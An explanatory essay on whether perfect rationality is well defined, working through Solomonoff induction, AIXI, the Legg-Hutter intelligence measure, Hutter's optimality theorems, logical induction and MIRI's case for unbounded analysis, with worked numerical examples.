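# Studying intelligence at its limit: AIXI, logical induction and decision theory, and whether perfect rationality is well defined

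## What does it mean to study intelligence in the limit?

One way to study intelligence is to work out mathematically what happens as an agent's intelligence grows without bound. The AI researcher Richard Ngo described this method in 2020 and included three bodies of theory in it: AIXI, the definition of an agent that learns and acts as well as possible in an unknown world; logical induction, an account of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements; and decision theory, the study of what makes one choice better than another. He compared the method to Einstein's thought experiments about ever-increasing speed, though he doubted that intelligence makes sense at its limit.

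### The basic concepts

An *agent* receives observations and chooses actions, and its *environment* is whatever responds to those actions with new observations. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this with a gambling game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle, a player guesses whether none, one or two will land heads. The player wins both coins for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one, and the game repeats. The player is the agent, and the system that tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing its next action based on the history so far. One policy is "always guess one". Another is "guess one for the first hundred rounds, then guess whatever has come up most often", which would do better if the coins were heavily biased.

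*Utility* is a number for how much an agent values an outcome, and *expected utility* is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose an agent wins a dollar for correctly guessing how many heads two fair coins will show, and a dollar counts as one unit of utility. The coins show one head half the time, two heads a quarter of the time and no heads a quarter of the time, so guessing "one" has an expected utility of 0.5 and either of the other guesses has 0.25. AIXI receives its utility as *reward*, a number that the environment sends with each observation.

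A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains tomorrow, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does not. A bookmaker who sells them both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whether or not it rains. The buyer's mistake is assigning the two outcomes probabilities that add up to 120%. Frank Ramsey (1931) and Bruno de Finetti (1937) argued that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability to avoid such losses.

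A *Turing machine* is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a finite list of rules. For example, a Turing machine can add one to a number written as a row of 1s by moving to the end of the row and writing another 1. A *universal Turing machine* can run the program of any other Turing machine, much as a laptop can do the work of a pocket calculator. A function is *computable* if some Turing machine works out its value for every input and then stops. The function that takes *n* to the *n*th prime number is computable, but no Turing machine can compute, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

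The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. In symbols, K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }, where p is a program, l(p) is its length, and U is the universal Turing machine that runs it, known as the *reference machine*. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. The shortest program that produces a typical record of a trillion coin tosses is about as long as the record itself. K is not computable, so we can only approximate it.

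Kolmogorov complexity matters to the theory of intelligence because it lets us write Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations, as a formula. Legg and Hutter give the example of an intelligence test that asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10. But the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, and for k = 5 it gives 58. Both rules fit the observations equally well, and the reason to answer 10 is that "2k" is the shorter rule.

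### What grows without bound

Intelligence in the limit can mean at least three things. An agent might have unlimited computing power, so that it can work out every consequence of what it knows before it acts. It might have unlimited time to learn, but do only a finite amount of work each day. Or it might have the highest possible score on some measure of intelligence. These do not always go together. For example, a computer that searched every game of chess to the end and then picked the worst available move would have enormous computing power but a very low score.

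Legg and Hutter define an agent's intelligence as its expected reward summed over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. AIXI has the highest possible score on this measure, but it needs unlimited computing power. Lower-scoring agents include, in ascending order, one that acts at random, one that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations, and one whose table goes back two steps instead of one. Even a very fast computer could not run AIXI exactly, because its definition relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which cannot be computed. Unlimited time is less central to the definition than unlimited computing power. AIXI makes the best choice that its starting assumptions allow from the first step, although Legg and Hutter also cite proofs about how its performance improves in the long run.

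Logical induction studies reasoning as time goes to infinity while computing power stays finite. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that revises its probabilities for mathematical statements day by day, and an ordinary computer with enough memory could in principle carry out any given day's work. The paper's standard of good reasoning is a weakened form of the ban on Dutch books, under which no efficient betting strategy that risks a limited amount may make unlimited profit against the algorithm's probabilities. If no quick method predicts the far digits of π, for instance, the algorithm learns to give about 10% to the claim that the *n*th digit is a 7, for large *n*, but this doesn't guarantee anything about its probability for a particular digit on day five. One drawback the paper lists is that its guarantees hold either in the limit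 or asymptotically, with poor bounds on how long convergence takes.

Decision theory is harder to place. It usually grants the agent whatever computing power it needs, which the agent could use to work out what would happen after each available action and take the one with the highest expected utility. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), object that this leaves "what would happen" undefined. A deterministic program in a deterministic world takes exactly one action. Asking what would result from its other actions means asking what would follow if a computation had an output that it does not have, and more computing power does not settle what that question means. Decision theorists still disagree about what to score, so they cannot simply take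 a score to its maximum.

### The case for starting with an agent nobody could build

Soares and Fallenstein wrote their agenda to prepare for AI systems more capable than people, and they argue for idealised theory mainly on safety grounds. They doubt that testing can establish how a powerful system will behave outside the tests. As an example, they cite a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm (a program that improves designs by variation and selection) to design an oscillator. The resulting design used tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Engineers who had tested the algorithm on a virtual board without radio waves would not have foreseen this.

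For that reason they also want a formal understanding, which they divide into two parts. Designers need a precise statement of the problem a system is to solve and an explanation of why that particular system should solve it. The explanation has to wait until there is a system to explain, but work on the statement can start now. One way to arrive at it is to describe an unbounded agent that solves the problem exactly.

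In an essay on its approach, MIRI turned this into an exercise about a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to some robotic factories, whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Nobody knows how to write the program. It would be easy to describe if the goal were instead to get high scores from a sealed, indestructible box that poses questions and marks the answers. The program would treat every Turing machine up to some length as a hypothesis about the box, discard those that conflict with the observations, and give the answers that the remaining hypotheses, weighted by simplicity, predict will score best. This method does not work for diamond because each hypothesis predicts only observations and scores, and the program has no way to look inside a hypothesis and find the carbon atoms. MIRI proposes looking for problems like this one, which faster hardware would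 not solve. The article *unbounded analysis* states the underlying principle that anyone who cannot solve a problem with infinite computing power certainly cannot solve it with less.

In their agenda, Soares and Fallenstein argue only that certain theoretical insights should come before application where mistakes could kill people. They concede that in many cases application has come before theory, and they think that methods of reasoning they regard as unsatisfactory may be good enough to produce systems smarter than humans. One could accept all of this and still doubt that intelligence has a limit, since a problem can be clearly stated without having one perfect solver.

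### The example of chess

Both the agenda and MIRI's essay draw on the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a touring exhibit that appeared to play chess by clockwork. He correctly concluded that it hid a human player, but one of his arguments was that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that gears can do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no move in chess follows necessarily from the position on the board.

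Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described a procedure that answers Poe. It lists every legal move, every reply to each, and so on until each line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Every line ends because the rules make the game a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The procedure then works backwards from these endings. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. It is lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, and otherwise it is a draw.

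Shannon saw that no machine would ever play chess by searching every line to the end of the game. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰ lines. A machine that checked one line per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Shannon remarked that two players of unlimited intellect would draw colours, look at the pieces for a moment, and then either one would resign or they would agree a draw.

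In the same paper he then described a machine that could be built. It would look a few moves ahead and estimate the resulting positions with a rough formula: nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight, one for a pawn, and small corrections for weak pawns and freedom of movement. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later, in 1997.

Practical chess programs inherited a set of concepts from the ideal player. Deep Blue did not compute the full tree of moves, but its designers needed the idea of a tree, and of reasoning backwards through it, before they could think about which branches to leave out. Shannon's ideal program was unusable, but it was simple and would have cleared up Poe's confusion. Deep Blue was far more complicated, and *unbounded analysis* adds that Poe would have learned little from reading its code.

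Theory about an unlimited player supplied only part of what a working chess program needed. Alpha-beta pruning, which lets a program skip branches that cannot affect its choice, was a separate, later insight. Piece values came from observing limited players. Shannon took them from the maxims of experienced players, which he described as generalisations from many games. His perfect player has no use for them, because any winning advantage, however small, is as good to it as mate in one.

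Practical methods do not always come from brute-force ones. A computer with unlimited power could sort a list of names by trying every possible order until it found the right one, but even 20 names have more than 2 × 10¹⁸ orders. Good sorting programs instead use methods such as splitting the list in half, sorting each half and merging the results, and nobody needs the exhaustive version to understand them.

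Chess is also an unusually favourable case. The rules determine which moves are legal, when the game ends and who wins, and both players see the whole board, so every position has a definite value even before anyone calculates it. An agent in the wider world has no such rules. Somebody has to decide which environments it might face, how much weight each one gets and what counts as success, and the chess example doesn't show how to make those choices.

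### Three tests for a limit

It is easy to write down a symbol for something perfect without having defined it. *Unbounded analysis* describes a programmer who believes that an ideal chess program should choose the move with the greatest "ideal goodness". He writes the code that displays the board and accepts the opponent's moves, using random numbers as placeholders for the goodness. When he returns to replace them, he finds that he never knew what goodness was. "Perfect rationality" might turn out to be similarly undefined. It is well defined only if the limiting agent exists, it does not depend on arbitrary choices, and agents approach it as they become more capable.

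Speed, the subject of Ngo's comparison, passes all of these tests. It has a limit, the speed of light in a vacuum. That limit does not depend on who measures it or in what units, and a particle gets ever closer to it as it gains energy.

There may be no most intelligent agent, even if any two agents can be clearly compared. In the same way, one of any two different integers is always larger, but there is no largest integer. A limit of intelligence could exist, however, even if nobody could build the agent at that limit. The sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on has the limit 1, although it never reaches 1. So the fact that no computer can run AIXI does not rule it out as the limit of intelligence.

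An arbitrary choice can create a limit where there was none. If we rearrange the integers so that 7 comes after all the others, the new ordering has a last member only because we chose to put 7 there. Measures of intelligence also involve choices. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 per round with another that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per round. The first agent is ahead after 100 rounds, with a total of about 90 to the second's 36, but behind after 1,000, with about 900 to 936. Which agent is better depends on how many rounds we count, so a theory that ranks them needs a reason for counting that many.

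Even if a limit exists and doesn't depend on arbitrary choices, it might have little to do with agents that improve. An agent could approach the ideal in its results or in its behaviour, and the difference matters here. A chess program might beat every human opponent, and so come close to the ideal in its results, yet still sometimes throw away a win with a move the perfect player would never make. Poe failed to distinguish a perfect player from a strong one when he took the Turk's occasional losses as evidence of a human inside. As Shannon pointed out, Poe had assumed that a machine that always wins is as easy to build as one that wins sometimes.

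## What is AIXI, and in what sense is it the most intelligent agent?

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed AIXI around 2000. Its name combines "AI" with the Greek letter ξ (xi), his symbol for the probabilities the agent uses.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, points out that unlimited computing power would make it trivial to play perfect chess but not to drive a car, because nobody has stated exactly what problem a driver has to solve. He offers AIXI as a statement of the problem of AI in general. AIXI combines two older theories. Sequential decision theory describes the best actions for an agent that knows how its environment behaves, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, first published in 1964, describes how to predict data from an unknown source.

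### Predicting with every program

Suppose someone reveals a sequence of bits one at a time, and we want to predict the next one. Solomonoff's method begins with a universal Turing machine and a fair coin. We toss the coin to write each bit of a program, and then run the program. The chance of writing a particular 3-bit program is 1/8, and the chance of writing a particular program *p* of length l(p) is 2^(−l(p)). The *universal prior* gives each string x the probability that the output of this random program begins with x:

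ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)), where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x.

Simple strings get high probabilities because they have short programs. If some 100-bit program prints a million zeros, that string has probability at least 2^(−100). A fair coin would produce the same string with probability only 2^(−1,000,000).

To predict the next bit, we discard every program whose output conflicts with the bits so far and take a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions. Suppose the sequence began 0101010101. One program that fits prints "01" forever. Another prints "01" five times and then switches to ones, but it needs extra bits to specify when to switch, so it has less weight. The method therefore gives a high probability that the next bit is 0.

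Under an ordinary probability distribution, the probability that a sequence begins with 01 equals the probability that it begins with 010 plus the probability that it begins with 011. Under the universal prior, the first probability is larger than the sum of the other two, because some programs print 01 and then nothing else. These programs count towards 01 but not towards either continuation. Suppose the programs for 01 have a total weight of 0.10, of which 0.06 belongs to programs that next print a 0 and 0.03 to programs that next print a 1. The remaining 0.01 belongs to programs that print nothing more. An assignment of probabilities is called a *semimeasure* if the probabilities of the continuations can add up to less than the probability of the original sequence, but never to more. We can't simply delete the programs that stop printing, because identifying them all would require solving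 the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. But we can rescale the probabilities so that they add up properly, and Hutter treats the defect as minor.

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that these predictions converge to the truth whenever the source is computable. Let μ be the true source, which might be a deterministic rule or something random like a biased coin, and let K(μ) be the length of its shortest program. At each step, take the difference between the predicted probability of a 0 and the true probability, and square it. The expected total of these squared errors, over an infinite sequence, is at most

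K(μ) · ln 2 / 2,

plus a constant that does not depend on μ. If μ has a complexity of 1,000 bits, the main term is 1,000 × 0.693 / 2, or about 347. An error of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total, so leaving the constant aside, the predictor can be that far off only about 1,390 times on average, however long the sequence goes on. We cannot infer from the bound when those errors will happen.

The proof is short when the source is deterministic, as with the binary digits of π. Let a₁, a₂, a₃, … be the probabilities that the predictor gave to the bits that appeared. Their product is the probability that the universal prior gave to the whole sequence. This is at least 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program for the sequence, because that program alone contributes 2^(−K) to the sum. The predictor therefore can't keep giving low probabilities to the right bits. Taking negative logarithms shows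 that the values of −ln a add up to at most K · ln 2. Since (1 − a)² is never greater than −½ ln a, the squared errors add up to at most K · ln 2 / 2.

### Learning and planning

Unlike a weather forecaster's predictions, an agent's actions affect what it sees next. Hutter therefore uses programs that take the agent's actions as input and output observations and rewards. Each program is a hypothesis about the environment, and its starting weight is again 2 to the power of minus its length.

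An example with only two possible environments illustrates how the agent learns. One has a 3-bit program and the other a 5-bit program, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 when rescaled to add up to 1. The agent can take action A or action B, and before it acts it may see an observation that is much more likely in the 5-bit environment.

| | 3-bit environment | 5-bit environment |
|---|---|---|
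| Starting weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Reward for A | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for B | 0.5 | 1 |
| Probability of the observation | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weight after the observation | 0.31 | 0.69 |

Without the observation, the expected reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 for A and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 for B. The agent therefore picks A.

If the observation appears, the agent updates its weights by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each weight by the probability of the observation in that environment, which gives 0.08 and 0.18, and divides both by their total of 0.26. The new weights are about 0.31 and 0.69. The expected reward of A falls to 0.31 and that of B rises to about 0.85, so the agent switches to B.

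Now suppose the agent has to give up some reward to find out whether the observation appears. With probability 0.26 it appears, and the agent will take B and expect 0.85. With probability 0.74 it does not, and the weight of the 3-bit environment rises to about 0.97, so the agent will take A and expect 0.97. Before subtracting the reward it gave up to look, the agent can expect 0.94, compared with 0.8 if it acts straight away. It should therefore give up anything up to 0.14 to look first. Nobody has to program the agent to be curious, because the value of information follows from maximising expected reward over more than one step.

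The agent does this calculation backwards from the last step, alternating between an *average* over the observations it might receive and a *maximum* over the actions it could choose. Shannon's perfect chess player also worked backwards, but it assumed that the opponent would make the best reply, whereas this agent averages over the environment's possible responses.

Planning matters even without uncertainty. Legg and Hutter give the example of a playground slide. In the first two rounds, an agent can either rest at the bottom, earning 1/32 and then 1/64, or climb for no reward and then slide down for 1/4. An agent that maximised only its next reward would rest forever.

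### The full formula

AIXI applies the same procedure to every program instead of just two. At step k, it chooses

aₖ = arg max⟨aₖ⟩ Σ⟨oₖrₖ⟩ max⟨aₖ₊₁⟩ Σ⟨oₖ₊₁rₖ₊₁⟩ … max⟨aₘ⟩ Σ⟨oₘrₘ⟩ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ⟨q⟩ 2^(−l(q)).

The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, and the subscripts number the steps. The current step is k, and m is the last step the agent takes into account, called its *horizon*. The angle brackets show what each maximum or sum ranges over.

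The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The final sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ, meaning that q, run on the reference machine U with the actions a₁ to aₘ as input, prints exactly those observations and rewards. Each program contributes its weight, 2^(−l(q)), so the sum is the universal prior's probability for the whole course of events, including what has already happened. AIXI learns because programs that conflict with the agent's past contribute nothing.

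The next factor to the left, rₖ + … + rₘ, is the total reward from now until the horizon. The sums over observations and rewards weight that total by its probability, and the maxima select the best action at each later step, given what the agent will have seen by then. The "arg max" gives the action with the highest value, rather than the value itself.

The formula omits the step of rescaling the weights, which meant dividing by 0.26 in the small example, because dividing the value of every available action by the same number does not change which action is best. The formula also covers random environments, although each program is deterministic, because a random environment is equivalent to a probability distribution over deterministic ones. For example, tossing a coin ten times is equivalent to drawing one of the 1,024 possible lists of results at random from a hat.

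Hutter thinks the formula defines a unique agent, except for the horizon and details he regards as unimportant, including the choice of U.

### A definition of intelligence

To call AIXI the most intelligent agent, we need a way to measure intelligence. Legg and Hutter based their measure on ten informal definitions, most of them by psychologists. One describes intelligence as "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience", and others mention solving new problems or adapting to new situations. In all of them, someone interacts with an outside world, can succeed or fail, and does not fully know in advance what will happen. Legg and Hutter summarise them as follows: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

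They then replace each part of the sentence with mathematics, starting with the goal. We can tell a person what to aim for, but we cannot explain a goal to a dog, and we cannot assume that a machine understands language either. Animal trainers instead reward the behaviour they want, and Legg and Hutter do the same. Their agent always tries to maximise reward, and the environment determines whether reward comes from winning a game, solving a puzzle or something else.

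An agent's success in an environment is its expected total reward, but over an infinite future that total might be infinite. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 5%, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 0.6% as much as an immediate one, and the agent will not plan much more than 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter reject discounting because any fixed horizon is too short for some task. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. They instead consider only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. This lets them count every round when comparing an agent that earns quickly with one that explores first, and the environment's own schedule of rewards determines how much speed matters.

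Legg and Hutter take the "wide range of environments" to be all the computable ones that meet this condition. There are uncountably many mathematically possible environments, and most have no pattern for an agent to learn and could not be used to test an agent on a computer. Legg and Hutter also know of no evidence that a Turing machine could not simulate the physical universe.

There are still infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give each environment μ a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit of complexity K(μ). They weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because even an extremely complex environment can be easy, for example if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

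The intelligence of a policy π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ, and the sum runs over all these environments. Υ is the Greek letter upsilon.

Υ measures general ability, so it ranks specialists low. Deep Blue would score very well at chess, but the chess environment has little weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing useful in the others. Legg and Hutter conclude that it is less intelligent than even the simpler of their table-keeping agents. They argue for this ranking rather than calculating the two scores, because Υ is not computable.

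Intelligence in this sense also differs from success on a particular occasion. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. You get the note if you answer yes and lose it if you answer no. After a few rounds, any intelligent player will say yes every time. But the man plans to shoot anyone who says yes in the 13th round. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive by luck. An agent scores well on Legg and Hutter's measure if its choices work well on average across environments, with simple environments given the most weight.

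### Why AIXI has the highest score

The small example also shows why no agent can beat AIXI on this measure. Suppose its two environments were the only ones. A policy of always choosing A would score 1/8 × 1 + 1/32 × 0 = 0.125, and a policy of always choosing B would score 1/8 × 0.5 + 1/32 × 1, or about 0.094. These scores are the expected rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 from before, multiplied by the same constant. Choosing the policy with the highest expected reward, as AIXI does, therefore also gives the highest score.

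A policy's intelligence score is its expected reward under a prior that gives simpler environments more weight, and AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises expected reward under such a prior. Legg and Hutter therefore define the upper limit of intelligence as AIXI's score, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as the endpoint of their scale.

AIXI has the highest Υ because of how Υ was defined. Hutter defined the agent first, then an ordering that ranks policies by their expected reward under the agent's own prior, and Legg and Hutter derived Υ from that ordering. So to know whether AIXI is the most intelligent agent, we have to ask whether Υ measures intelligence.

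Legg and Hutter argue that if their one-sentence summary of the ten definitions is reasonable, and each step from it to the formula is sound, then the result deserves the name. One could accept the summary and still dispute a step. For example, Υ doesn't account for how much computation an agent uses, so an agent that needs a trillion years to find a good move scores the same as one that finds it immediately, as long as the environment pauses until each agent acts. Someone who thinks intelligence includes doing a lot with limited resources would want a different formula.

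### What Hutter proved about AIXI's performance

Hutter also tried to show that AIXI performs well by other standards. The natural comparison is with an *informed agent*, which knows the true environment from the start and acts optimally in it. AIXI has to learn what the informed agent already knows, and we can ask how much less reward it gets as a result.

Solomonoff's theorem implies that AIXI's predictions about the consequences of the actions it takes converge to the truth in any computable environment. However, good predictions do not guarantee good actions. Someone who always eats at the same restaurant can learn to predict its food perfectly and never find out that the one next door is better.

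Learning to act can also take much longer than learning to predict. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives an example similar to a combination lock, in which only one of a very large number of actions earns a reward. If the correct combination is an arbitrary string of 20 bits, there are about a million possibilities, and any strategy will find some combinations only after trying nearly all the others. For a sequence of similar complexity, Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error is only about 7, again leaving the constant aside. Prediction is easier because a predictor sees the correct answer after every guess, while someone at a lock learns only that the last combination was wrong. Every agent that doesn't already know the combination faces this problem, so it is not a fault in AIXI, but it rules out any general guarantee of fast learning.

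#### Pareto optimality

In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter proved his main results for any agent that gives a positive weight to each environment in some finite or countable set and maximises its expected reward under those weights. AIXI is the case in which the set contains all computable environments and the weights come from program length.

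A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment in the set and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proved that his agent's policy has this property. If another policy did at least as well everywhere and better somewhere, its weighted average reward would be higher than the agent's, because every environment has a positive weight. But the agent has the highest possible weighted average, so no such policy exists.

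Pareto optimality allows other agents to do much better in the environment we care about. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car. Google's system starts with extensive knowledge about roads, so a passenger would be far safer with it than with AIXI, which would have to learn to drive from nothing. AIXI is still Pareto optimal because Google's system would do worse in environments unrelated to driving. Hutter describes Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the set of environments that AIXI considers.

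#### Balanced Pareto optimality

Hutter's stronger result, which he calls *balanced Pareto optimality*, covers rivals that do slightly worse than his agent in a few environments but much better in others. If each gain or loss is multiplied by the weight of its environment, a rival's total gains can never exceed its total losses.

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, for instance, a rival that scores 0.1 lower in the first environment can score at most 0.4 higher in the second, while one that scores 0.1 lower in the second can score at most 0.025 higher in the first.

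The limit is looser for more complex environments. If one environment's program is 10 bits longer than another's, its weight is 1,024 times smaller, so a rival agent could gain up to 1,024 times as much there as it loses in the simpler one. The guarantee is therefore convincing only to someone who accepts that simple environments deserve so much more weight.

#### Self-optimisation

A policy is *self-optimising* in a set of environments if its average reward per step approaches that of the informed agent in each environment as its lifetime grows. Hutter proved that if any policy achieves this in a set, then the agent that maximises expected reward under a weighted mixture of that set does too. Strictly speaking, the theorem concerns a series of policies, one for each lifetime, and assumes that rewards are bounded and that the true environment belongs to the set.

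The proof compares Hutter's agent with any successful policy that exists. In each environment, the agent falls short of the informed agent by at most the other policy's weighted average shortfall, divided by that environment's weight. Suppose the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and some policy comes within 0.01 of the best average reward in both environments. Then Hutter's agent comes within 0.0125 in the first and 0.05 in the second. If the other policy's shortfall goes to zero everywhere, so does the agent's. But for an environment with a weight of 2^(−1,000), the proof multiplies the shortfall by 2^1,000, a number with 302 digits, so the guarantee may be of no practical use within any realistic lifetime.

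The theorem applies to *ergodic Markov decision processes*. In these environments, the next observation depends only on the last observation and action, and some policy keeps returning to every possible situation. A maze without one-way doors is an example, since an agent that takes a wrong turn can always walk back. For a finite set of such environments, the gap shrinks at least as fast as one over the cube root of the agent's lifetime. At that rate, cutting the gap to a tenth requires a lifetime a thousand times as long.

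The theorem does not apply to AIXI's own set of environments, because no policy is self-optimising there. Hutter demonstrates this with two environments that he calls heaven and hell. Both are computable, so AIXI has to allow for them. In one, a first action of 1 leads to a reward at every later step and a first action of 0 leads to no reward ever again. In the other, the effects are reversed. The agent cannot tell which environment it is in before it chooses, and it cannot undo a mistake afterwards, so no policy can do well in both.

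Legg and Hutter write that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent could. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) more precisely attributes this result to "a variant of AIXI". The variant considers only a restricted set of environments in which mistakes are recoverable, so a designer must already know that the true environment belongs to such a set.

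#### Optimal by definition

Hutter had hoped for more than these theorems. In 2003 he called an agent *universally optimal* if no other program could learn or solve problems significantly faster, and his main claim was that "we expect AIXI to be universally optimal". Part of his difficulty was making this expectation precise. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* identifies the major problem as finding a standard of optimality strong enough to be interesting but that some agent can still meet.

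He also suggested that we could instead regard AIXI as optimal by construction, which needs no further proof. Statisticians already do this in simpler cases. If a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds, and we assume that all odds are equally likely at the start, an exact strategy maximises the gambler's expected winnings. Many people call that strategy optimal without asking how it compares with a gambler who knows the odds. On this view, AIXI is the best possible agent for anyone who starts with the universal prior, and the theorems only measure how much worse it does for not knowing the environment. I think this is the most defensible sense in which AIXI is the most intelligent agent, but it depends entirely on whether the prior is justified.

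### Compression, prediction and planning

The textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) calls AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior" and describes it as a combination of algorithmic information theory, Bayesian inference and sequential decision theory. Roughly, these supply its accounts of compression, prediction and planning.

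Better predictions allow better compression. A computer can store a symbol in about −log₂(a) bits, where a is the probability it gave that symbol beforehand. A symbol given a probability of 1/4 takes 2 bits, and one given 1/2 takes only 1. The proof of Solomonoff's bound uses the same fact in reverse, since the total prediction error is limited if a short program can produce the sequence. Hutter has created a prize for losslessly compressing text from Wikipedia (The Cartesian Cafe, 2024). To predict the next word of an encyclopedia article very well, a program would have to learn a good deal of grammar and general knowledge.

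An agent needs more than perfect compression, because a compressor has no reason to prefer one future to another. Rewards supply that preference, and planning uses the predictions to choose the actions expected to earn the most reward. Hutter argues that most known aspects of intelligence, including creativity, learning and language use, can be expressed as the pursuit of some goal. The formula for AIXI has no separate part for any of them. Legg and Hutter likewise treat intelligence as the effect of abilities such as reasoning and planning, whatever those abilities are in a given agent. If drawing an analogy would help to earn reward, AIXI will act as a good user of analogies would, because its search covers every possible course of action.

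## Does the most intelligent agent depend on arbitrary choices in its definition?

AIXI weights each environment by the length of its shortest program, and that length depends on the programming language. The theory does not single out one language as correct. Changing the language makes little difference to prediction, but it can completely change how an agent acts.

### The invariance theorem

Suppose a programmer wants to run programs written in one language on a computer that understands only another. She can write an interpreter, which is a program in the second language that reads programs in the first and carries them out. She writes it once and then puts it in front of any program she likes. If the interpreter is c bits long, no object's shortest program can be more than c bits longer in the second language than in the first. For two reference machines U and V,

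K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

where c depends on the two machines but not on the object x. An interpreter in the other direction gives a similar inequality with its own constant. This is the *invariance theorem*: changing the reference machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. Theorists commonly take it as a licence to pick any universal machine and define everything else in terms of it, as *Law without law* (2017) does.

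The constant can be very large. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, imagines recording a million coin tosses as a string s. On an ordinary machine, s almost certainly has no program much shorter than a million bits, so its probability under the universal prior is about 2^(−1,000,000). Suppose a second machine prints s if its input is 0. If the input begins with 1, the machine ignores the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The second machine is also universal, since it can run any program by adding one bit to it, but it gives s a probability of more than 1/2.

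A predictor that uses the second machine starts out expecting s, but it recovers quickly. If the true sequence is all zeros, s will probably differ from it within the first few bits, and the predictor then discards the program that outputs s. The other programs are each one bit longer than before, which adds only about 0.35 to the main term of Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error. The bias does little harm because the predictor sees every bit regardless of what it predicted, and can test all its hypotheses against each one.

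### A bias the agent never corrects

AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not necessarily of those it never tries, so a false belief about an untried action can last forever.

Jan Leike and Hutter turned this into a proof in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They take any computable policy, such as "do nothing", and describe an environment where every later reward is zero once the agent departs from that policy. Until then, observations and rewards have the same probabilities as under an ordinary universal prior.

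Leike and Hutter then define a *dogmatic prior*, which gives the penalising environment a weight of 1/2 and multiplies all the weights in the ordinary prior by ε/2, for some small ε. It still counts as a universal prior because every computable environment keeps a positive weight.

If ε is 0.01, then after rescaling, the penalising environment has a weight of 1/(1 + ε), or about 0.99, and the ordinary prior has the remaining 0.01. Suppose doing nothing has an expected reward of 0.05 under the ordinary prior, on a scale where 1 is the most any agent could get.

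| | Penalising environment | Ordinary prior | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.99 | 0.01 | |
| Do nothing | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Do anything else | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.01 |

AIXI does nothing, even if another action would earn close to the maximum. While it does nothing, the penalising environment and the ordinary prior give the same probability to everything it sees, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights at 0.99 and 0.01. Only the result of another action could distinguish them. AIXI is sure to keep doing nothing as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01 that way. Below that level, it has little to lose and may try something else.

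AIXI normally explores when the information is worth more than the reward it gives up. Here it explores too little because it is 99% sure that exploring would lose it all future reward. An agent with good evidence for that belief would be right not to explore, so the fault is in the prior.

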